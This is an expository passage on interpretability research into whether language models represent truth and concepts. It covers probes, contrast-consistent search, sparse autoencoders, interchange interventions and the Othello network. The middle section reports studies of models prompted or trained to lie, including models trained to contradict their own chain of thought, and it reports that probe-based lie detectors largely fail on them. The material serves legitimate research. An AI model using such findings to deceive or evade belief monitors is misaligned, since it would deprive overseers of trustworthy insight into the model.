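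Then they tested the probes on negations of some of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. They added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but the new probes still got only 53% to 60% of the negated facts right.

A probe can do worse than guessing if it reads whether two things go together:

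| Statement | Do the city and country go together? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |

A probe for the second column would classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Poulis and colleagues found almost exactly this in layers 4 to 10 of their model, where probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, probes trained only on plain statements also worked on negated ones.

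This improvement is good evidence that the later activations contain something closer to truth. A linear probe can't calculate the last column by adding one weight for "go together" and another for "not", because going together has to raise the score when "not" is absent and lower it when "not" is present. So the network must have combined the two before the probe read the activations. A random network could also combine them by accident, but then nothing would lead a probe trained only on plain statements to pick out the right combination.

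Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that two directions account for the earlier failures. A general direction distinguishes true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated, and a second direction reverses for negated statements. Using both directions, they classified a test set of clear truths and lies with 94% accuracy from the layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions shifts around this layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction explains about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explains about a third, and in later layers the general direction explains more than the reversing one.

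But the choice of layer can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their probes failed in the last few layers of the model. Their model was older, and their more flexible probes may have been more likely to learn quirks of the training statements.

### Looking for truth without labels

Labels limit a truth probe to what people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid them by using the logic of truth. For each yes-no question, they wrote one text with the answer "Yes" and another with the answer "No". They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe couldn't just read the last word. The probe then gave each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimised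 the average of

$$\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that always outputs 0.5. For "Are cats mammals?", the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and his colleagues called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS).

They tested CCS on ten sets of questions and averaged the results over five models, leaving out a sixth because it had trained on nine of the ten sets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

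They also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, to encourage the models to answer incorrectly. Most of the models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one model's answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that a probe could find what a model had represented as true even when its output was false.

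Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favour truth. Choose any yes-no property of the questions. If a question has the property, let $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$, and otherwise let $p^+=0$ and $p^-=1$. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. For example, the property could be "mentions an animal":

| Question | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Loss | Probe's answer | Right answer |
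|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is Paris in France? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is Paris in Japan? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute such a property from a model's activations, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They asked the model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data no longer did better than chance on the reviews. The two standard methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. Many of the CCS probes did too, but others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not.

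In a more realistic version, the prompt contained an opinion from a character called Alice that was unrelated to the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, so her opinion was a good guide to what would come next. This strengthens the worry about truth, because ordinary text is full of opinions that help predict the next word but may be false.

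The activations still contained the reviews' sentiment, as a less prominent division within each of Alice's two groups. CCS failed because it found the wrong consistent property. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to reduce this problem by normalising the activations differently, so that prominent but irrelevant differences matter less. A larger set of logical tests might also help, but Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures would still pass.

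### How far a truth direction reaches

Work with labelled statements has been more encouraging. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used carefully chosen simple statements and found truth directions that transferred across topics and sentence structures. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, Marks reports that transfer was better in larger models among versions of LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every model has a truth direction but reports a high degree of generalisation. Poulis and colleagues report that transfer in that study was strong for logical variations on a statement and weaker for general-knowledge questions.

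One possible reason is that harder questions take more steps. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two.

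The model may have failed to work out some of the answers. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so the results can't show whether the model lacked a concept of truth or failed to count. But the 0.82 shows that at least some of the information was available in a form the first probe didn't find. The truth direction also changed with the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones.

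Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on a wider range of statements, covering definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. These probes may detect whether a statement is correct according to the relevant source, rather than whether it is true in the ordinary sense, since "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true here even though Frodo doesn't exist.

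The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. To collect these, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a made-up biography of an expert who preferred a certain answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a lie. But the model might reasonably change its answer if it treats an expert's opinion as evidence, and then the probe would be right not to flag it.

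Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all the kinds of statement together, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that both broad and narrow truth directions exist, and that poor transfer between two narrow probes doesn't rule out a broad direction. But they acknowledge that a probe with thousands of weights could be combining several narrow directions into something that looks general.

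They also show that the angle between two truth directions can be misleading. Two probes with the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, but if the second activation never varies, they always give the same answers. The activations in this study varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A similarity measure weighted toward the dimensions that vary predicted transfer between probes with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle. So two probes with very different weights may be reading the same concept.

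### True, expected or in character

What is true sometimes differs from what the user has asked the model to write. Ying and colleagues paired true and false statements with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They counted the true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe that followed literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations near 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they followed neither very well.

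Ying and colleagues also cite *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) as evidence that, when a model is prompted to deceive, probe outputs match the answer it was told to give rather than the facts. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models playing such characters, and people reviewed every answer.

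Many of the probes failed, especially when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. That comparison is harder because a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the model is playing a role. The probes may have accurately read what the character would consider true, which differs from what people mean by "true".

Grading a lie detector is hard without knowing what the model has represented as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to give answers opposite to the conclusions in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Cooney checked that these hidden conclusions carried over to other tasks. He compared four detectors, two of them activation probes. When 31 ordinary models of up to a trillion parameters were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models.

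On the specially trained models, both probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words got much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, and it did so partly because Cooney had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their conclusions. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

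### Measuring the four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used linear probes to measure all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use). They applied the probes to both the model's main activations and the outputs of individual attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism.

Large models did well on accuracy, since their activations strongly distinguished true claims from false ones. Coherence was only moderate. When Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on diverse data, they found consistent truth directions across domains, which supports uniformity. To test use, they changed the activations along the probe's direction, and the model's behaviour changed reliably. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the evidence fits some standard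 philosophical accounts of belief.

This is the best case so far that some models have a state for truth, because it doesn't depend on accuracy alone. But the moderate coherence is a weakness, and the finding about uniformity has the same limitation as Ying and colleagues' finding. A probe trained on many domains can be consistent across them and still fail on a domain that wasn't in its training data.

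The two studies suggest different answers about whether models use the truth directions that probes find. Ying and colleagues changed the activations of a smaller Llama model while it answered factual questions. Most of the narrow truth directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, but the general direction slightly reduced it. A probe can therefore read truth across many domains from a direction that doesn't help the model answer correctly. Even a direction that does affect the answers may do so by a route the model doesn't normally use.

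### Features that nobody asked for

A probe can only find concepts that someone thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns its own list of features from a model's activations, without labels. It rewrites each list of activations $a$ as a sum of a few features,

$$a\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a fixed starting point, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature fires, which is zero for most features at any one time. Training reduces the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total of the $f_i$, or else it limits how many features can fire at once.

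An autoencoder usually has more features than the model has activations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* used autoencoders with 16,384 features for each layer of Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584 activations per token. For a Llama model, it used autoencoders with 32 times as many features as activations. The people who train an autoencoder choose how many features it has, so we can't use that number to tell how many concepts a model has.

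The features come without names. A researcher, or another language model, usually reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a short description, such as "horses". This is a good way to find out what strong firings have in common, but it gives no information about passages on horses where the feature stays silent. Suppose we check such a feature on 10,000 passages:

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
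|---|---|---|---|
| About horses | 196 | 304 | 500 |
| Not about horses | 4 | 9,496 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The feature's precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 196 out of 200, or 98%. Its recall, the share of horse passages it catches, is 196 out of 500, or 39%. Someone who read only the passages where it fired would think it an excellent horse detector. It classifies 97% of all passages correctly, but a detector that never fired would classify 95% correctly. An accurate concept needs both high precision and high recall, and this feature's recall is low.

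The missing cases may be due to feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose the model represents horses and racing with perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, and the text mentions racing only with horses. A passage about a farm horse then has activations $u$, and one about a racehorse has $u+v$.

An autoencoder could describe the racehorse with two features, "horse" and "racing", each firing with strength 1, so the penalty would apply to a total of 2. It could instead use a single "racehorse" feature that points in the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and fires with strength $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training would favour a "horse" feature that fires for farm horses but not for racehorses.

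In this example, the model's activations contain the direction $u$ at full strength for every horse, including racehorses. A linear probe for "horse" would detect both farm horses and racehorses, even though the autoencoder's feature misses the racehorses. So a feature with poor recall is weak evidence that the model's concept is wrong, because the error may come from the tool used to read it.

In a related effect called feature splitting, an autoencoder with a longer list of features may have separate ones for racehorses, ponies and cavalry, and none for horses in general. Each could be precise, and together they might cover nearly every horse, but a researcher who expected one feature per concept would find that each missed most horses. She couldn't conclude from the longer list that the model groups animals more finely than people do, because the model's activations would be the same whichever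 autoencoder she used.

An interpretable feature may also have little to do with what the model has learned. Even a network with random weights turns the word "horse" into a fairly consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder trained on that network could find a feature that fires on the word, and a researcher could correctly label it "horse". It therefore helps to compare the model's features with those found by the same kind of autoencoder on a random network. A feature that also fires for "mare" and "stallion", and for a passage that describes a horse without naming it, is much better evidence of a learned concept, provided that the random network has no such feature. Even then, the model might not use the feature when it predicts a later word such as "saddle".

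## Intervention studies: testing whether a concept is used

If a language model uses a "horse" feature to predict the word "saddle", switching the feature off should make "saddle" less likely. But many other kinds of damage would do that too, so this result isn't conclusive. Pushing activations along a truth direction isn't conclusive either. In a stricter test, researchers start with a hypothesis about how the network works out its answer. They then make a change for which the hypothesis predicts one particular output, and check whether the network produces it.

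### Swapping a value between two inputs

Geiger and colleagues discuss a same/different task that is small enough to test this way by hand. In the simple algorithm, $b_1$ is 1 if the first pair of objects match and 0 if they don't, and $b_2$ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is "yes" if $b_1=b_2$.

Suppose the only objects are a star, written as 1, and a circle, written as 0. The following network, a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, turns the four objects $a_1$ to $a_4$ into four internal values:

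$$h_1=\max(0,a_1-a_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,a_2-a_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,a_3-a_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,a_4-a_3).$$

It outputs "yes" if $h_1+h_2=h_3+h_4$. No single value here is $b_1$ or $b_2$. We hypothesize that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together serve as $b_1$, with two zeros meaning "match", and that $h_3$ and $h_4$ together serve as $b_2$.

To test this, we use an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input and a source input, then run it on the base input again, but replace $h_3$ and $h_4$ with their values from the source run.

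| Run | Objects | $b_1$, $b_2$ | $h_1$ to $h_4$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | star, star; circle, star | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no |
| Source | star, circle; circle, circle | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no |
| Base after the swap | star, star; circle, star | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts "yes", because $b_1$ and $b_2$ are now both 1, and the network outputs "yes". It output "no" for both inputs before the swap, so it can't be repeating an earlier output. The test would have failed if we had supposed that $h_3$ alone played the role of $b_2$, because we would have copied a zero over a zero and the network would still have output "no".

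After the swap, the network's internal values wrongly represent a circle and a star as a matching pair, so the network gives the wrong answer. The test therefore shows that these values meet Harding's three conditions for a representation: they carry information about the second pair, the network uses that information, and they can misrepresent the pair.

A probe can't show whether a network uses a value it has computed. Another network might compute $d_1=[a_1=a_2]$ but then ignore it and calculate the answer in one step from all four objects. A probe could still read $b_1$ from $d_1$ without error. If we copy $d_1$ from the source above into the base, $b_1$ and $b_2$ would both be 0, so the algorithm predicts "yes". But this network still answers "no", because its answer doesn't depend on $d_1$.

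Causal abstraction generalises the test. Let $\mathcal L$ be the network and $\mathcal H$ the simpler algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate the network's values into the algorithm's values, and let $\omega$ translate each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\mathcal L_i)=\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\quad\text{for every permitted intervention } i,$$

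where $\mathcal L_i$ stands for all the network's values after intervention $i$. In words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the algorithm.

Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The first network above scores 100%. For the network that ignores $d_1$, swapping $d_1$ gives 50%, which is the baseline on this task for a state that has no effect on the answer. The network's answer never changes, and the algorithm predicts no change in the half of swaps where the base and the source have the same $b_1$.

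### Searching for the right direction

The hand-built network keeps $b_1$ and $b_2$ in separate neurons, but trained networks usually spread each variable over many neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with a network that decides whether two statements are both true. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two neurons:

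$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2.$$

It answers "both true" if $h_1+h_2$ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

Suppose we think $h_1$ stands for the first statement. We take the base (0, 1) and replace its $h_1$ with the value from the source (1, 1). The first statement should now count as true, so the output should be "both true". But the copied value is 0.60 and the base's own $h_2$ is 0.94. These add up to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "not both".

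The hypothesis fails only because we looked at single neurons. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we undo this rotation in the activations, make the swap, and then rotate them again, we get $h_1=0.60$ and $h_2=1.28$. These add up to 1.88, and the network gives the predicted answer.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of rotated dimensions to assign to each variable. They start with an initial rotation, make many swaps, and compare the network's answers with the algorithm's. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the answers agree more often, while the network's weights stay fixed.

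Geiger and colleagues used this method on a network that solved the same/different task perfectly, even for objects not in its training data. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm that computes both $b_1$ and $b_2$, in a network with 16 neurons per layer.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation, 8 dimensions per variable | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
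| Best match found by searching groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Groups of neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In the first layer, the network behaved exactly as the algorithm predicts, which nobody could have seen by examining groups of neurons. The scores fell to chance in later layers, probably because the network had already combined the two comparisons. Another hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing later, scored about 0.5 everywhere.

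This is close to the best possible evidence that a network uses the concept people would use. But the scores are the best of three runs, and they were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation. So the researchers also tried the method on untrained networks with random weights. It did no better than chance on small networks, but it scored higher when each layer had orders of magnitude more neurons than the network's 16 inputs. A perfect score is therefore much stronger evidence for a network with 16 neurons per layer than for one with thousands.

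### The Othello network

The best-known intervention studies examine a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in Othello. It was trained on lists of moves, without any picture of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read the colour of the disc on each square. Linear probes did poorly, but small neural-network probes did well.

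A nonlinear probe might have computed part of the board state itself, so the researchers also edited the network's activations to represent a different board. The network's predictions changed to match the new board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates why this matters with an imaginary bird that listens to an Othello game and calls out legal moves. The bird has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that shows the current position. If you move a seed and the bird's next calls match the altered grid, it must be using the grid.

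At this stage, there was evidence that the network represented the board accurately and used that representation, though the researchers claimed control over its behaviour only "in certain situations". No one had yet explained why the linear probes had failed.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) gave the explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Suppose an activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's, so no fixed weight on this activation can pick out black discs. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" avoids this problem, and theirs was highly accurate by the fourth layer when tested on 1,000 new games. They could also change a disc's recorded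 owner by adding a single direction to the activations, and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

The researchers had first looked for colour, but the network represented the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". The two concepts carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but the network's suits its task better. The rules for legal moves are the same for both players, so with "mine" and "yours" one version of them is enough. If the researchers had tried only linear probes for colour, they could easily have concluded that the network had no good representation of the board.

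*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes could read the board even from a single-layer transformer. This makes it less likely that such networks work out the board by playing through the game, because a transformer can carry out only about as many successive steps as it has layers, and an Othello game can have 60 moves.

In 2024, four researchers writing on the AI Alignment Forum concluded that the Othello network had learned a "bag of heuristics". *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of one. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 have discs on them, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs", meaning that player's. (D4 is one of the four central squares that have discs from the start.) The rule is right when the move has trapped discs on B4 and C4 between A4 and the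 player's own disc on D4. It is wrong about C4 if the player already owned B4, the opponent owned C4, and the move was legal because it trapped a disc along a diagonal. In that case no disc on this row flips, so C4 still belongs to the opponent. The network can still be right about C4 if enough of its other rules outweigh this one.

Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the network didn't learn the rules of Othello as a person would. That seems right, but their criticism applies to how the network works out the board, not to the resulting representation. If a large set of local rules gave the right owner for every square in every game, the representation would be accurate. In practice, we should expect it to fail in unusual positions, where the local rules are less reliable. The network would also probably have to learn many new rules for a larger board, while a person who knew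 the rule for trapping discs could play on it immediately.

More recent work suggests that both findings are right. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The paper also uses decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to describe what individual neurons respond to. So the network could have many local rules that all contribute to a single board representation. This doesn't conflict with the behavioural tests in which fine-tuned Othello networks merged boards with the same legal moves, since those tests measured what a network reuses for a new task.

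### Two networks that draw the same skull

The Othello network makes occasional mistakes, which its untidy rules might explain. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks with practically identical outputs. Each network takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. The picture is a complete record of the network's outputs, and researchers can draw each neuron's activity the same way.

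The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made new pictures by altering the networks that drew the parents. Nobody had set out to breed a skull. The second network had the same layout but started with random weights, and the researchers used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull.

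In the bred network, most of the neurons' pictures are symmetrical from the early layers onward, and the outline, eyes, nose and mouth have separate neurons. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final output. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the mouth or make an eye wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the whole face. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a picture of a butterfly.

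Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several separate mechanisms produce a single regularity, such as the symmetry, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The function $y=|x|$ shows how equal outputs can hide this difference. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it as a test case. Here are two ways to compute it:

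$$y=k\,\bigl[\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)\bigr],\qquad y=k_1\max(0,x)+k_2\max(0,-x).$$

When every $k$ is 1, the two formulas give the same output for all $x$. If we change $k$ to 1.2, the first still gives a symmetrical V, only steeper, because one number sets the slope of both sides. If we change $k_1$ to 1.2, only the right side of the second gets steeper, because each side has its own number.

Lehman and Stanley tested whether this affects learning. They repeatedly trained networks on one part of the input range, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back again, and measured the damage to the pattern elsewhere. Unified networks kept the original pattern much better than networks trained from scratch, but training them towards a slope too far from the current one could still break their symmetry.

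A unified representation can still contain the wrong concept. Lehman and Stanley point out that $|x|$ is identical to a triangle wave between −1 and 1. A network could have a unified representation of the wave, with one weight controlling its frequency. The two functions would agree on all the training data, but at $x=1.5$, $|x|$ is 1.5 and the wave is 0.5. Lehman and Stanley allow that there may be no single best choice.

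The skull experiment is the clearest demonstration that networks with the same outputs can differ internally, though there are several reasons for caution. The disorder might appear only when looking at single neurons, as in the 20-degree rotation example. But the difference remained when Kumar and colleagues combined neurons in other ways and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They also chose which weight changes to print, but they say these are representative, and they have published the rest.

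A more serious objection is that the comparison favours the bred network. Picbreeder alters networks and keeps those whose offspring people like, so it tends to select networks in which small changes have attractive results. The trained network learned from only one picture, and a picture of a closed mouth doesn't show that mouths can open. If it had learned from thousands of skulls with different expressions, it might have developed separate controls for them. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might help, but think that fractured representations could persist where data are scarce. Gradient descent also can't be the only cause, since an earlier study that evolved networks towards fixed Picbreeder images produced bloated networks too.

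Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This may mean it had separate ways of adding different things. But wrong answers are weak evidence about models whose answers are right, and GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake.

It also isn't clear that the trained skull network misrepresents anything. No one has found a state in it that represents a mouth and activates in the wrong place. Its fault is that it lacks concepts suited to drawing other faces, so someone who only wants this one skull has no reason to prefer the bred network.

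### Rocks that run programs

All tests of causal abstraction depend on a translation between the network and the algorithm, and if the translation is contrived enough, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this objection to theories of computation long before researchers began swapping activations to test networks.

Suppose a rock warms up in the sun and passes through four slightly different physical states, $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$. To make it run a program that alternates between A and B, we count $s_1$ and $s_3$ as A, and $s_2$ and $s_4$ as B. The rock has then gone through the program's states in the right order. We could do the same for any other program, so if running a program takes only such a translation, every rock runs every program.

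The usual reply, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that the rock matches only what the program did on one occasion. A real computer would also have run the program correctly on different inputs, and its parts affect each other as the parts of the program do. Interchange interventions seem to test this, since they compare how the network and the algorithm would behave after each change.

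Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that even this isn't enough if the translation can be as complicated as we like. In that case, any algorithm for the task passes every interchange test on the network. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible answer. It also assumes that there are finitely or countably many inputs and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

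For example, each input in the same/different task gives different activations, so a translation can assign each set of activations the right $b_1$ and $b_2$, together with a serial number for the input. Swapping $b_2$ often creates a combination that no input has, such as $b_2=1$ with the serial number of an input whose second pair doesn't match. The translation can map this combination to any unused activations, so we choose ones that make the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. Every swap then gives the predicted answer, but only because we built those answers into the translation.

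Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can learn such translations in practice. With rotations, scores on the same/different task fell in the third layer, as in the original study. With a flexible nonlinear translation, scores were nearly perfect in every layer, and even a network with random weights scored over 80%.

They then studied sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. They tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With the nonlinear translation, randomly initialised models of every size got a perfect score, although they couldn't do the task at all.

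### Restricting the translation

The natural response is to allow only simple translations. Li and colleagues do this in their definition of a world model, and distributed alignment search allows only rotations. In the experiments on names, rotations scored close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope from a method that detects what a model has learned.

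But a restriction can also hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a size, so the same symbol in two places has the same direction. A method that gives each place its own set of dimensions would miss this. Sutter and colleagues find the results with rotations intuitively persuasive but admit they can't justify the restriction formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

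A simple translation may also find structure that was already in the data. Li and colleagues point out that a table of how often words occur near each other contains a rough linear model of facts such as each country's capital. If a network's input were such a table, a linear map from the network's activations to capitals would show little about what it had learned.

Another response is to require that the translation work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear translation scored poorly. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model tracks people. This is probably the more important requirement, because it doesn't depend on guessing in advance how a network stores its concepts. But it only helps if the new cases differ enough from the training cases, since the same translation did well on new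 sentences with familiar names.

Geiger and colleagues are less troubled by the theorem and are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any translation, because the translation does tell us how to control the network. But they don't think a contrived translation explains much, since it doesn't help us predict what the network will do next. They cite work in which researchers located the variables a model used and could then predict how it would do on variants of the task. If the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

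### An illusion, or an ordinary direction?

Interventions that use only a rotation, without a more complicated translation, can also give misleading results. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping activations along a learned direction can change the output as predicted even when the network never uses that direction.

Suppose a network classifies whether a city is in France, and has three activations. The first, $u$, is 1 for French cities and −1 for others, but later layers don't use it. The second, $v$, would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every real input. The third, $w$, is 0.5 for French cities and −0.5 for others. The network outputs "yes" if $v+w$ is positive, so on real inputs its output depends only on $w$.

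We take Tokyo as the base and Paris as the source. Swapping $u$ has no effect because the network ignores it, and swapping $v$ has no effect because it is 0 for both cities. But swapping along the diagonal direction, in which $u$ and $v$ increase together, changes Tokyo's values from $u=-1$ and $v=0$ to $u=0$ and $v=1$. Now $v+w$ is 0.5, and the network answers "yes", as predicted. The swap works because it uses the difference in $u$, which the network ignores, to change $v$, which is otherwise unused, so a direction can look like the network's state for "in France" even when the network doesn't use it that way.

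Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that reasonable explanations would also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They blamed the cases found in practice on how the direction had been trained and tested. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) Directions in real networks often include a part that later layers ignore, and this needn't be a problem. If $v$ were also 1 for French cities and −1 for others, and the network relied on it, the same diagonal swap would change Tokyo's $u$ and $v$ to 1 and 1, the values French cities normally have. The description of what the network uses would then be roughly right.

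Both sides have a point. An intervention is better evidence about normal operation when it leaves the network in a state it could reach without the intervention. In the misleading case, the swap gives $v$ the value 1, which no real input produces. In the same/different network at the start of this section, the swap gave four zeros, which are the activations the network has for two matching pairs.

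### What a successful swap leaves open

A swap can pass all these checks without showing exactly what a state represents. An example comes from the work that introduced distributed alignment search, which used a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. When the sentences contain "not", the implication usually runs the other way. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first word ("taxi") implies the second ("car"), and another for whether the sentences contain "not".

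Geiger and colleagues found a perfect match with this algorithm in the ninth layer, which suggested that BERT had a state for "implies". They then used a second rotation to divide that state almost perfectly into one part for each word. Swapping one word's part gave the result predicted for that word 97% to 98% of the time. The state was therefore a record of the two words, such as "taxi" and "car", from which later layers could work out the relation. The original swaps succeeded because copying both words also copies the relation between them.

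In the same/different network, a similar search inside the state for the first pair scored only 0.51, so this state seems to record whether the objects match and not which objects they are. Both networks were always right on their tasks and scored perfectly in the first round of swaps. But a network that stores only the words may have learned what to do with each pair separately, with no general concept of implication, which would matter if we gave it a new pair.

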